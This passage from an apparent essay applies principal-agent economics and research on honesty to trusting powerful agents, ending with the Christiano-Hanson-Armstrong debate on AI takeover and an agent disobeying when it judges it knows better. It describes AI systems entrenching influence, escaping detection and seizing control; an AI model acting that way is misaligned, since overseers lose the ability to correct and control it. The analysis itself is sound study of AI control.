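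The evidence is enough to reject Glaucon's claim in its literal form, because many people stay honest when they could safely take a few dollars. But the stakes in these studies were far smaller than the kingdom Gyges gained. The top prize in the original die-roll study was worth about $4, or $12 in a version with tripled stakes. The largest prize in the synthesis was $50, and the fullest wallet held less than $100.

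### From one situation to another

The private die roll measures a group's honesty on one occasion, but a principal usually wants to know whether a person who was honest in one setting will be honest in another. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May studied this in *Studies in Deceit* (1928). They gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in classrooms, at home, at parties and in athletic contests. In one test, the children graded their own papers without knowing that the researchers had already recorded their answers.

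Hartshorne and May found that children who cheated in one kind of test were only slightly more likely to cheat in another, with correlations typically around 0.2. The children were much more consistent when the situation hardly changed, such as when they had a second chance to copy from an answer key. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a set of specific habits rather than a single trait, but later researchers who reanalyzed the data found a modest general tendency toward honesty.

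Recent work also finds some consistency. Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which people who cheated on laboratory tasks were more likely to cheat elsewhere, including the civil servants whom Hanna and Wang studied. Among the repeat participants in Zurich, 66% of those who first claimed five francs claimed five again, compared with 38% of those who first claimed three or less. Overall, however, second claims did not differ significantly between people who had made different first claims. One good act can also make the next one less likely. In the experiment by Rahwan and colleagues, people who resisted cheating when the stakes were high then gave a smaller share of their earnings to charity.

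### Experiments on the force of situations

Other psychologists changed the situation and observed how much conduct changed. In Stanley Milgram's first published obedience experiment (1963), a scientist told 40 men to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The men didn't know the shocks were fake, and 26 of them continued to the highest level, 450 volts. When the scientist left the room and gave his orders by telephone, some participants secretly gave weaker shocks than they reported, and only about a fifth went to the highest level. Participants behaved better with less supervision because the supervisor was the one telling them to do wrong.

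John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent 40 seminary students one at a time to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Half the students were going to speak about the Good Samaritan, the biblical traveler who stops to help a wounded stranger. Of these, 53% helped, as did 29% of the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to show whether the topic mattered.

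The Stanford prison experiment, in which ordinary students became abusive within days of putting on guards' uniforms, has lost much of its reputation as the most dramatic evidence of all. Thibault Le Texier examined its archives for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) and found that the organizers had told the guards what results they wanted and how to treat the prisoners. On one recording, a student acting as warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. The most notorious guard later said he had been playing a part. Philip Zimbardo, who ran the experiment, defended it, but guards who were following instructions tell us little about how the role alone would have affected them. The volunteers may also have been unusual, given what the 2007 advertisements showed about people who volunteer for a study of prison life.

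### The situationist argument and its critics

The philosophers Gilbert Harman, in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), used this research to challenge a very common belief. Montmarquet, in *Moral Character and Social Science Research*, describes the belief as the idea that people have a disposition to make and act on appropriate moral judgments, and that some have more of it than others. The challenge, known as situationism, runs as follows:

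1. If people had broad traits such as honesty or compassion, they would behave consistently across the many different situations that call for those traits.
2. They do not. Correlations between situations are low, and small details such as being late change what most people do.
3. So few people, if any, have such traits.

Harman concluded that character traits of the ordinary kind may not exist. Doris accepted narrow traits, such as honesty about exam answers, that last for years but do not carry over to other settings. On this basis, he also advised that someone whose spouse is away should decline a flirtatious colleague's invitation to dinner instead of trusting themselves to stay faithful.

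The Philosophers' Magazine's *How Little We Know About Character* counts more than 50 articles and at least a dozen books in the debate that followed. Gopal Sreenivasan, in *Errors about Errors* (2002), questioned whether Hartshorne and May had measured honesty at all. One of their tests gave children the chance to lie to keep a classmate out of trouble, which a child might consider loyal. Another left coins lying around, and some children may have thought they could keep what they found. A low correlation between such tests could mean that children disagreed with the researchers about what honesty required. This is a good objection to some of the tests, but a weaker one to the test that let children copy from an answer key, because copying is hard to mistake for loyalty.

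Rachana Kamtekar (2004) argued that situationists misunderstand character. They treat each trait as a separate tendency to produce one type of behavior, whereas philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have understood character as the way a person weighs all the considerations that bear on a choice. A seminary student who hurried past the sick man may have been keeping a promise to the people waiting for him. Kamtekar's account helps explain why decent people acted differently when late. It is less useful to a principal trying to predict what people will do, because an outsider rarely knows which considerations someone will face or how they will weigh them.

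Christian Miller argues in *Moral Character* (2013) that most people have consistent traits that are neither virtuous nor vicious. Someone might be disposed to cheat when they would benefit and nobody would know, but to keep the cheating small enough that they can still think of themselves as honest. The partial liars in Zurich fit this description well. Such a person's behavior looks inconsistent if you count honest acts, but it is fairly predictable if you know their motives.

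The psychologist William Fleeson asked people to record their behavior several times a day for a few weeks. In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), he reports that an ordinary person was sometimes outgoing and sometimes withdrawn, and varied over time almost as much as people in general do. But each person's average was very stable from week to week. Fleeson concluded that a trait is a whole distribution of behavior, and that situationists were right about single acts and their opponents about averages. His participants described traits such as extraversion, which they had no reason to hide, so honesty might not follow the same pattern.

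### From many acts to one

Simple statistics show how both sides could be right. Suppose that conduct in any two situations correlates at r = 0.2, and that a principal averages a person's conduct over n situations. The reliability of that average is the correlation it would have with the average of another n situations of the same sort:

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 20 situations this is 4/4.8, or about 0.83, which is high. But the correlation between the average and one new act is only

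√(r × reliability) = √(0.2 × 0.83) ≈ 0.41.

Reliability cannot exceed 1, however long the record is, so this correlation cannot exceed √0.2, or about 0.45. The last column of the table assumes that conduct follows a bell curve.

| Past acts observed | Reliability of their average | Correlation with one new act | Chance that someone with an above-average record acts better than average next time |
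|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 61% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 64% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 | 65% |

The ceiling exists because, at a correlation of 0.2, lasting differences between people account for only a fifth of the variation in conduct. The other four-fifths depends on how a particular person responds to a particular occasion. The effects of different occasions cancel out over a long record, but a single new act still reflects the effect of its own occasion.

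A shop owner can therefore rely on a cashier's record much more to predict how the cashier will handle another 20 small temptations than to predict what the cashier will do if left alone for one night with everything in the safe. Even if the cashier's record over 20 situations is better than about 98% of other people's, the cashier has a 19% chance of behaving worse than average that night. With an unlimited record just as far above average, the chance would be 16%.

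A cashier can behave worse than average and still not steal. Correlations measure how people rank against one another, so they can be low even when nearly everyone behaves well. If 99% of cashiers would leave the safe alone, the owner can trust this one without looking at the record. The situation often affects the outcome more than the choice of person does, as the study of hurried seminary students shows. A principal who knows what most people do in the decisive situation has information that no individual's record contains.

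The calculation also assumes that the decisive act is as similar to the earlier acts as they are to one another. If the earlier acts were small temptations under supervision and the decisive one is a large temptation without supervision, the connection is probably weaker. If each earlier act correlated with the decisive one at only 0.1, twenty of them combined would correlate with it at about 0.20, and an unlimited number at about 0.22. A single earlier act similar enough to the decisive one to correlate with it at 0.3 would predict it better than all of them combined.

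## Obeying from fear of punishment or from belief in the rules

A cashier may leave the safe alone because a camera is running, or because she accepts that her employer has the right to decide what happens to the money. Her record looks the same either way, but the two reasons lead to different predictions about what she will do when the camera is broken.

### Two accounts of compliance

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offense when they expect more satisfaction from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else, but their benefits and costs differ. The expected satisfaction from an offense is

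pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where Y is what the offender gains, f is the punishment in money terms, p is the probability of conviction, and U converts money into satisfaction. For someone who cares only about the average result, this reduces to Y − pf. If a convicted clerk must hand back her gain G and also suffer a penalty P, then f is G + P, and the formula becomes the left side of the clerk's inequality, (1 − q)G − qP.

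A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine costs an offender the same on average as a 5% chance of a $2,000 fine. People who dislike risk will fear the larger, rarer fine more, and people who enjoy risk will fear it less. Becker cites studies of seven kinds of serious crime in the United States, in which the chance of conviction usually affected the number of offenses more than the severity of punishment did. He infers that offenders, on balance, like risk.

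The expected penalty is the probability of conviction, p, multiplied by the punishment, f, so it is zero if either is zero. A twenty-year sentence does not deter someone whom no court will convict. Becker's theory therefore predicts that an agent who becomes hard to punish will offend more. Some people may still obey the law, because Becker allows for differences in people's willingness to break it, though he doesn't try to explain where that willingness comes from.

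According to Hamilton's summary in *Understanding Legal Compliance* (1991), the psychologist Tom Tyler argues in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people obey mainly because they think it is right, either because the law matches their own morals or because they consider the authority legitimate. Tyler concentrates on legitimacy because authorities can influence it more easily than people's morals. He argues that legitimacy depends mostly on whether authorities follow fair procedures, and that people judge fairness partly by whether they had a chance to give their side, even if they lost.

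Legitimacy matters most where morality gives people little reason to obey. In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler notes that nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong but some Americans see nothing wrong with copying software or ignoring parking laws.

| Why the agent obeys | If nobody can punish the agent | If the agent stops respecting the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the penalty | Disobeys whenever it pays | Obeys for as long as the penalty lasts |
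| Belief that the authority is legitimate | Still obeys | Loses this reason to obey |
| Personal morality | Still keeps the rules that match it | Still keeps the rules that match it |

Most people probably have all three reasons, which may affect one another. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, argue that threats can weaken people's own commitment to rules and authorities. If they are right, a principal who relies heavily on penalties may leave the agent with less reason to behave well once the penalties stop working.

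### How strong the evidence for legitimacy is

Tyler's main evidence came from Chicago, where interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 residents in the spring of 1984. They asked residents about their views of the police and courts and how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering. A year later they called 804 of them again, of whom 291 had dealt with the police or courts in a matter that affected them personally. Tyler concluded that morality and legitimacy influenced compliance more than self-interest did.

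Hamilton admires the design, since no experimenter could ethically assign people to bad experiences with the police. But she warns that the analyses of change over time used the smallest samples, and that other causal models might fit the data equally well. The study compared people who feared punishment more with people who feared it less. None of them had become impossible to punish, so the study is only indirect evidence about agents who have.

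Later studies have found a weaker link. *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) combined 64 studies with 112,313 participants. People who thought the authorities acted fairly also tended to consider them legitimate, with a correlation of 0.47. But belief in their legitimacy had a correlation of only 0.14 with obeying the law or intending to. If both follow a bell curve, someone with an above-average belief in legitimacy has about a 54% chance of being more law-abiding than average. In studies that followed people over time, the correlation was 0.225, or 0.19 after a correction for missing unfavorable results.

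Believing that the authorities are legitimate may also lead people to see them as fair. Walters and Bolger describe an earlier study by Walters of young men with long histories of delinquency. Those who considered the authorities legitimate at 18 were more likely to think at 19 that the authorities treated people fairly, but perceptions of fairness at 18 did not predict legitimacy at 19. Perhaps some people have a more favorable attitude to authority, which makes them more law-abiding and more inclined to see its decisions as fair.

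The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep pressed this objection in a debate with Tyler in volume 13 of the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (2017). They accepted that perceived fairness, legitimacy and compliance are correlated, but argued that nobody had established that policies which make the police treat people more fairly also make people obey the law more. Tyler conceded that little research on policing had tested this, but replied that large bodies of work in social psychology and management made the theory plausible enough to act on. Nagin and Telep answered that they and Tyler now agreed about the evidence and disagreed mainly about how frankly to tell policymakers that it was weak.

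Newer work has not settled the matter. A doctoral thesis by Posch, based on a randomized trial in Scotland and several experiments with online volunteers, supports the claim that fair treatment affects how legitimate people think the police are. However, *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep's review of the studies published since their first essay, still found a lack of evidence for a causal effect on compliance. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* reaches much the same conclusion about three decades of research.

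### Income that nobody else reports

Fear of detection is easier to vary than belief in an authority. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) reports an experiment that varied that fear among more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported.

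Taxpayers deal with the same tax authority for both kinds of income, so its legitimacy is a poor explanation for the difference. In the next stage, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers, which let Kleven and colleagues set aside the possibility that people with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, are less honest than others. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on the income that third parties reported.

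Denmark's overall compliance is therefore high in large part because most income leaves a record that the taxpayer does not control. Wage earners' nearly perfect returns are very weak evidence of how honest they would be if they could hide their wages.

### Brazilian mayors in their last term

A term limit removes one penalty for misconduct. Since a constitutional amendment in 1997, Brazilian mayors have been able to run for a second consecutive term but not a third. Voters can refuse to reelect a first-term mayor who steals, but they can't punish a second-term mayor this way, even though both have the same powers and face the same criminal law.

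*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2009) compared the two groups using a federal audit program that began in 2003. A public lottery picked the municipalities, and 10 to 15 auditors spent about a week in each one checking accounts, inspecting public works and hearing complaints. Ferraz and Finan coded the reports on 496 municipalities, counting fraud in purchasing, diversion of public funds and inflated prices as corruption. In Itapetinga, for example, officials announced contracts for school lunches one hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother bid in time.

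Second-term mayors misappropriated an average of 7.4% of the federal money that the auditors examined. The share for first-term mayors was 2.0 percentage points, or 27%, lower. When Ferraz and Finan controlled for the characteristics of mayors and municipalities, the gap was 2.7 points, or about $55,000 per municipality.

The lottery determined which places the auditors visited but not which mayors were in their second term. Second-term mayors had already won reelection, so they may have been more able politicians, and that ability might also have helped them steal. They had also had four more years to learn how to steal and to find accomplices. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with several narrower groups.

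| First-term mayors in the comparison | How much more second-term mayors misappropriated (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All, with controls | 2.7 |
| Those who replaced an incumbent, adjusting for how close the election was | 2.9 to 3.7 |
| Those who later won reelection themselves | 4.0 |
| Those who had been mayor in an earlier period | 3.9 |
| Those who had been mayor or a local legislator | 2.9 |
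| Those who had held office before and later won reelection | 5.6 |

Where an election was very close, chance largely decided whether the municipality got a first-term or a second-term mayor, so the municipalities should have been similar. First-term mayors who later won reelection were presumably about as able as second-term mayors, and former mayors had already had time to learn the job. The gap remained in every comparison. The standard errors ranged from 1.1 to 2.0 points, so the differences between the rows mean little.

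Second-term mayors who ran for higher office in 2006 misappropriated 4.9 points less than other second-term mayors, although they had held power for just as long. Incentive shift predicts this difference, which is hard to explain if years in office had worsened everyone's motives. Ferraz and Finan advise caution, however, because a bad audit may have discouraged some mayors from running.

The gap was almost 10 points in municipalities with no local radio station or newspaper and 1.4 points in those with one, and it was also small where there was a public prosecutor. Perhaps journalists and prosecutors deterred second-term mayors when voters no longer could. But in Ferraz and Finan's model, the gap can also be small because dishonest mayors who expect exposure see no point in behaving well, so they steal during their first term and lose the next election. First-term conduct is then worse,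 and the mayors who win a second term are more honest. Where exposure is unlikely, voters learn little from a clean first term, because dishonest mayors who want reelection behave well too.

### A larger set of audits

The 27% figure has not held up well as a general estimate. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, used the language model GPT-4 to classify 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015, about 185,000 pages. Auditors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find any corruption under a first-term mayor, where the average likelihood was 77%. The share of money involved was 0.15 points lower, about 6% of the average, and neither that difference nor the difference in the number of cases was statistically significant. The comparison of close elections also produced small, statistically insignificant effects.

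Classification errors probably do not explain the contrast. The model's figures for the share of money correlated with human coders' figures at 0.44 to 0.47, while the human coders' figures correlated with one another at 0.48 to 0.71. Dahis and colleagues found the same pattern as Ferraz and Finan for the audits of 2003 and 2004. The effect was close to zero from 2005 to 2012, including in the human-coded data, and large again from 2013 to 2015.

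One plausible reason is that the courts took over part of the voters' role in deterring misconduct. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution and conviction within five years than those elected in 2000, and the risk fell sharply for those elected in 2012. Both first-term and second-term mayors feared the courts, so losing the fear of voters may have mattered less while prosecutors were active. This fits Becker's theory, but with only four terms to compare, other changes could have produced the same pattern. Dahis and colleagues also found some evidence that the rapidly growing Workers' Party had recruited less honest first-term mayors in the middle years.

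Even in the original data, most of the money that auditors examined under second-term mayors showed no sign of corruption. Honesty may explain some of that restraint, but so may fear of prosecution and the mayors' other ambitions. A term limit removes only the threat of losing re-election, so the mayors' conduct does not show what they would do if nobody could punish them.

### When the agent thinks it knows better

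Under Tyler's theory, an agent may keep obeying a principal that cannot punish it, as long as it still regards the principal as legitimate. That legitimacy may become harder to maintain as the agent grows more capable. Walters and Bolger, drawing on Tyler's work, describe a legitimate authority as one that people see as competent and deserving of obedience. An agent that comes to think the principal incompetent could lose this reason to obey, even if the principal has always treated it fairly.

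Tyler and Mentovich distinguish between trust in an authority and a sense of obligation to obey it, and someone can stop trusting an authority but still feel obliged to obey it. A civil servant may think a minister's plan is foolish, argue against it, and then carry it out because the minister has the authority of an elected government.

Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right attitude. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate over people if following its directives would help them act on the reasons that apply to them better than relying on their own judgment would. An agent who knew better than the authority would then often have no duty to obey, and an agent who wrongly believed it knew better would reach the same conclusion. David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that someone may know best what a country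 should do without having any right to rule it. He calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. An agent who accepted Estlund's view could be certain that the principal was wrong and still feel bound to obey.

Loyalty to a cause is a less stable basis for obedience than a sense of obligation. A review of Milgram's obedience experiments in the same *Annual Review* volume argues that participants gave the shocks because they identified with the scientist's goals and believed they were doing good. People who obey for that reason may stop once they decide that disobeying would serve the cause better.

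Surveys of citizens and police provide little evidence about how long a sense of obligation lasts in someone who is sure of knowing better. Hamilton suspects that this sense has limits even among ordinary citizens, since being free to speak about a potato shortage may not satisfy people who have too few potatoes to eat. To predict how an agent will behave, a principal should look at past disagreements. A subordinate who argued against an order and then carried it out, when she could have refused without suffering for it, has given much better evidence of lasting obedience than one who agreed with every order.

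## What agency theory predicts when the agent grows stronger

Agency theorists mostly leave the sense of obligation out of their models. They study how a principal can get good conduct from an agent who feels no obligation, and how that conduct changes as the agent becomes harder to watch or replace.

### Hidden action, hidden information and agency rents

A principal may be unable to see what an agent does once hired, such as whether a night guard patrols or sleeps. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard. The agent may also know something important that the principal doesn't know when hiring, such as that the guard intends to steal. This is hidden information, or adverse selection. A candidate's disposition is hidden information, and unnoticed misuse of power is hidden action.

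Jensen and Meckling divide the costs of an agency relationship into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring. The agent spends money on "bonding", which means guaranteeing good behavior or promising compensation for bad. Even then, some of the agent's decisions will not be the best ones for the principal, and the value this loses is the "residual loss". A shop owner might pay for cameras, and the manager might pay for an outside audit to reassure the owner, yet the shop still earns less than if the owner ran it.

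*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. The owner can't see the effort. He can see when the machine breaks down, but that depends partly on luck. If he could see the effort, the best contract would pay a fixed fee for an agreed amount of work. Since he can't, the repairman's pay has to depend on how long the machine runs, which exposes the repairman to a risk he dislikes. With Holmstrom's numbers, the repairman makes half as much effort as he would if the owner could see it, the machine's expected life is half as long, and a combined measure of the two men's welfare is a quarter lower. Holmstrom also proved that in this kind of model any extra information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off.

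An agency rent is what an agent gains, beyond the pay needed to hire it, because the principal cannot fully observe or control what it does. In an example adapted from Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, a gold miner has a two-thirds chance of a rich find if he works hard and a one-third chance if he doesn't. The mine's owner sees the find but not the effort. If working hard costs the miner the equivalent of $30, the bonus for a rich find must be at least $90 to make the effort worthwhile, because hard work raises his chance of getting it by only one-third. With a $90 bonus, a hard-working miner collects $60 on average, which leaves him a rent of $30 after subtracting the cost of his effort.

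The bonus still leaves the owner much better off. If a rich find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, it raises the owner's average profit from $1,000 to $1,440. But the rent grows when results are weaker evidence of effort. If a lazy miner had a one-half chance of a rich find, the bonus would have to be $180 and the rent would be $90.

The owner could recover the rent by charging the miner in advance for the job. According to *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey of the work that won Holmstrom and Oliver Hart the Nobel prize in economics, an agent who has enough money and doesn't mind risk can buy the whole project for a fixed fee, and then has every reason to work hard. Most miners don't have the money. Akerlof and Katz studied employers who cannot demand a deposit from new workers, and found that in several simplified cases a wage premium costs the firm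 less than letting workers shirk early on.

### A condition for staying honest

The threat of dismissal can also keep an agent honest if the job is worth keeping. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) presents a well-known model of this. A simpler version divides time into periods.

Suppose an agent earns a wage w in every period. If the relationship ended, it would get its outside option, u, instead. It values each period at δ times the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1. The agent can now betray the principal for a one-off gain g, and c measures its moral reluctance to do so. With probability p, the principal finds out and dismisses the agent, which keeps the gain.

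From the next period on, the job is worth δw + δ²w + δ³w and so on, which adds up to δw/(1 − δ). The outside option is worth δu/(1 − δ). Dismissal therefore costs the agent δ(w − u)/(1 − δ), and the expected loss is p times that. The agent stays honest when

g ≤ c + δp(w − u)/(1 − δ).

Considering a single betrayal is enough, because an agent that can't gain by betraying once and then returning to honesty can't gain from a longer series of betrayals either. *Efficiency Wages* (Acemoglu, 2024) uses this "one step ahead deviation principle" to derive the equivalent condition for the Shapiro-Stiglitz model.

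The moral cost c corresponds to H in the clerk's inequality, and p corresponds to q. But the penalty is now the loss of future pay, so its size depends on how much better the job is than the alternative. The table shows what happens to an agent with no moral cost (c = 0), a wage of 10 and δ = 0.9. The last column shows how much the principal would have to pay to deter a gain of 18.

| Outside option (u) | Chance of detection and dismissal (p) | Largest gain deterred at a wage of 10 | Wage needed to deter a gain of 18 |
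|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 18 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 26 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 29 |

In the first row, the agent will turn down almost two periods' pay to keep the job. The outside option might rise to 9 because the agent has learned skills that rivals want, and the chance of detection might fall to 0.1 because the principal no longer understands the work. Together these changes make the threat of dismissal 95% weaker as a deterrent, even though the agent's motives have not changed.

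Rearranging the condition with c = 0 gives the premium that the principal must pay over the outside option:

w − u = g(1 − δ)/(δp).

This premium is an agency rent. It rises in proportion to the temptation and falls as detection improves. In the table it is 4 when the chance of detection is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.1. If the agent's new position also made the possible gain ten times larger, the premium would be 200. A sensible principal would pay that only if the agent's work was worth more, and would otherwise do without the agent.

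If the outside option rises above the wage, dismissal is no longer a penalty. An agent that can earn 11 elsewhere will leave a job that pays 10, and before leaving it will take whatever it can if the gain g exceeds its moral cost c. The condition for honest conduct is then just g ≤ c. The principal can raise the wage above 11 or rely on c. Prison or a fine would also deter the agent, but only while someone can impose it.

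Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that a worker's outside option depends on the rest of the market. If there were no unemployment, a worker fired for shirking could start an equally good job at once, so everyone would shirk. Firms raise wages to prevent this and then hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment gives workers a reason to fear dismissal. In their model, dismissal carries no stigma, because all workers are alike and a new employer learns nothing from it. Outside the model, a bad reputation can lower the value of the outside option, u, and so deter people who would otherwise steal.

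They also found that workers who are likely to leave anyway need higher wages to stay honest, because they have less to lose, like Brazilian mayors in their last term. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a related model in which young workers try hard to convince future employers of their ability, then stop trying near the end of their careers. Gibbons and Murphy (1992) found that chief executives' pay depends most closely on performance near retirement, which suggests that boards know about the problem.

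### Hold-up

An agent with leverage can also profit without betraying anyone. In a hold-up, one side waits until the other has committed to the relationship and then demands better terms. Contracts cannot rule this out, because nobody can foresee every circumstance, describe it in writing and prove it to a court.

Suppose a manufacturer must spend 60 to adapt its factory to a part that only one supplier can make. If the part costs nothing to produce and the finished product brings in 100, the project is worth 40 overall. But once the manufacturer has spent the 60, the supplier can refuse to deliver, and if they bargain as equals, each will get 50. The manufacturer would then lose 10. If its managers expect this, they won't adapt the factory, and both sides will lose a worthwhile project even though no hold-up took place.

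In the simplest bargaining model that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences presents, the two sides split equally whatever they gain by cooperating. If their joint product is worth b, and the agent could get v on its own while the principal would get nothing, the agent receives v + (b − v)/2. With b = 100, an agent with no alternative gets 50, and one that could get 60 on its own gets 80, even though it never uses that alternative.

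Ownership matters for the same reason. Whoever owns a machine that the work requires can refuse to let the other side use it. Giving the machine to the agent improves the agent's alternatives, which encourages it to develop its skills but gives the principal less reason to invest. It may also lead the agent to work too hard at attracting outside offers to bid up its pay, and the principal may then do better to keep the crucial assets.

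### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Contracts and ownership settle who has formal authority, while real authority depends on who has the information. Many professionals and public agencies have real authority over the people they serve.

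A minister who has time to study 80 files a month makes most of the decisions herself when her department produces 100 files. When it produces 1,000, her officials in effect make 920 of the decisions, though she still signs every file. Her formal authority hasn't changed, and no official has done anything wrong. But the officials can now slant more decisions without her noticing, so p in the honesty condition has fallen.

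Aghion and Tirole say that urgent decisions, lenient rules and multiple superiors, like overload, increase a subordinate's real authority. Greater real authority leads the subordinate to show more initiative but reduces the principal's control. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a paradox in the theory. A principal might get a better-informed agent by staying ignorant, because an agent has less reason to learn about a problem if a well-informed principal may overrule it. A principal can therefore have good reasons for each step that makes an agent harder to control.

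### Loyal or competent ministers

Rulers face an especially dangerous version of this problem. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, Egorov and Sonin (2011) argue that a well-informed minister is a greater risk to a ruler because he can better judge which plots are likely to succeed. Weak and vulnerable dictators therefore tend to hire mediocre but loyal subordinates.

Competence matters even if ministers all have the same motives. Suppose that one plot in ten would succeed, and that joining a plot is worth 100 to a minister if it succeeds and −50 if it fails. A minister who can't tell which plots will succeed expects 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 from joining, so he always refuses, while a minister who can tell joins only the one that will succeed. Both may serve quietly for years while only weak plotters approach them, and the ruler could not tell from their conduct which of them would join a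 strong plot.

Egorov and Sonin also conclude from their model that the best punishment for a failed plotter would be milder than death, but that a dictator cannot credibly promise such leniency. They offer this as one reason why democracies usually have more talented people in government.

*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) connects the problem to what subordinates could get elsewhere. A minister whom no other ruler would employ has a low u in the honesty condition, so he has a lot to lose if his patron falls. A talented minister may have less to lose, because the next ruler may also find him useful. Some rulers sought this kind of dependence by employing slaves and eunuchs, with mixed results.

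All of this is simple theory. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the vizier model's two creators calls it a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is ill-suited to precise estimates.

### The dispute over more capable agents

In 2019, economists and AI researchers began to debate whether these models make AI look more or less dangerous. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a gradual catastrophe in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as reported profits, instead of what people want. In his scenario, systems that seek influence then become entrenched, and humans eventually cannot recover control.

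The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), replied that this does not fit the large literature on agency. He found it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so people who get twice as much from their agents also lose about twice as much to them. For AI to leave humans worse off overall, losses would have to grow much faster than benefits, and he knew of no agency research that supported this.

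That research has identified many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, difficulty replacing agents and easy coordination among them. Other things being equal, intelligence is not on the list. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents, and they typically predict modest rents. Hanson suspects that a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers would do better with more capable ones.

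Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), answered with examples of real monarchs. Richard III, the "protector" of the young Edward V of England, deposed him, and Edward was probably murdered. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest when he was already an adult. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study settings where strong institutions punish outrageous behavior, and that most of the literature is irrelevant without such institutions.

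Under the honesty condition, if the possible gain doubles and the chance of detection stays the same, the premium for honesty doubles, which is the proportional growth Hanson expects. If the chance of detection also falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the premium rises tenfold. If the agent no longer needs the principal, threatening to dismiss it will not work. Hanson may well be right that intelligence does no harm when other things are equal, but they are unlikely to stay equal, because a more intelligent agent is likely to find larger gains, hide its actions better and have more alternatives.

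Armstrong's examples are weaker evidence than they look, because he chose them for their endings. As one reader replied, he would need to show that advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones. Another reader suggested that greater ability might make successes better and failures worse. In that case, capable advisers could help a young monarch on average, as Hanson claims, and still be dangerous enough to justify Armstrong's fear.

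The literature's lack of findings about intelligence is also weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, because economists have rarely modeled an agent who is smarter than the principal. In Holmstrom's model, for example, the principal knows every action open to the agent and can work out which one a rational agent will choose under any contract. But a person who employs a much smarter agent may overlook the action that does the damage. An economist could add an unforeseen action to a model, but the result would follow almost directly from how harmful the economist assumed the action to be.

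Findings from one model may not carry over to another. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that the best pay scheme is sensitive to how luck affects results. It can even be best to pay an agent less for a moderate result than for a terrible one, if only lazy agents produce moderate results. Many models also assume that a court will enforce the contract, which Armstrong disputes. A comment under Hanson's post calls such objections generic excuses, since no literature can cover every combination of assumptions. That complaint would be fair if the omission were minor, but the two sides disagree about whether the principal can understand and punish the agent at all.

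Agency rents may also be the wrong thing to measure. A steward could take only the usual rents for twenty years, save them, and then hire soldiers to seize the estate. The models would not count the loss of the estate as an agency rent. Christiano's catastrophe could happen the same way, with AI systems gaining influence through ordinary rents and using it later.

### AI systems as agents

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare AI systems to people working under incomplete contracts. Developers train some systems with a reward function, which scores what the system does and, like a contract, can't cover every circumstance. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its way, but a human mover whose contract pays only for moving boxes will walk around the vase, because if she broke it, she would expect to pay for the damage, lose her reputation or feel ashamed.

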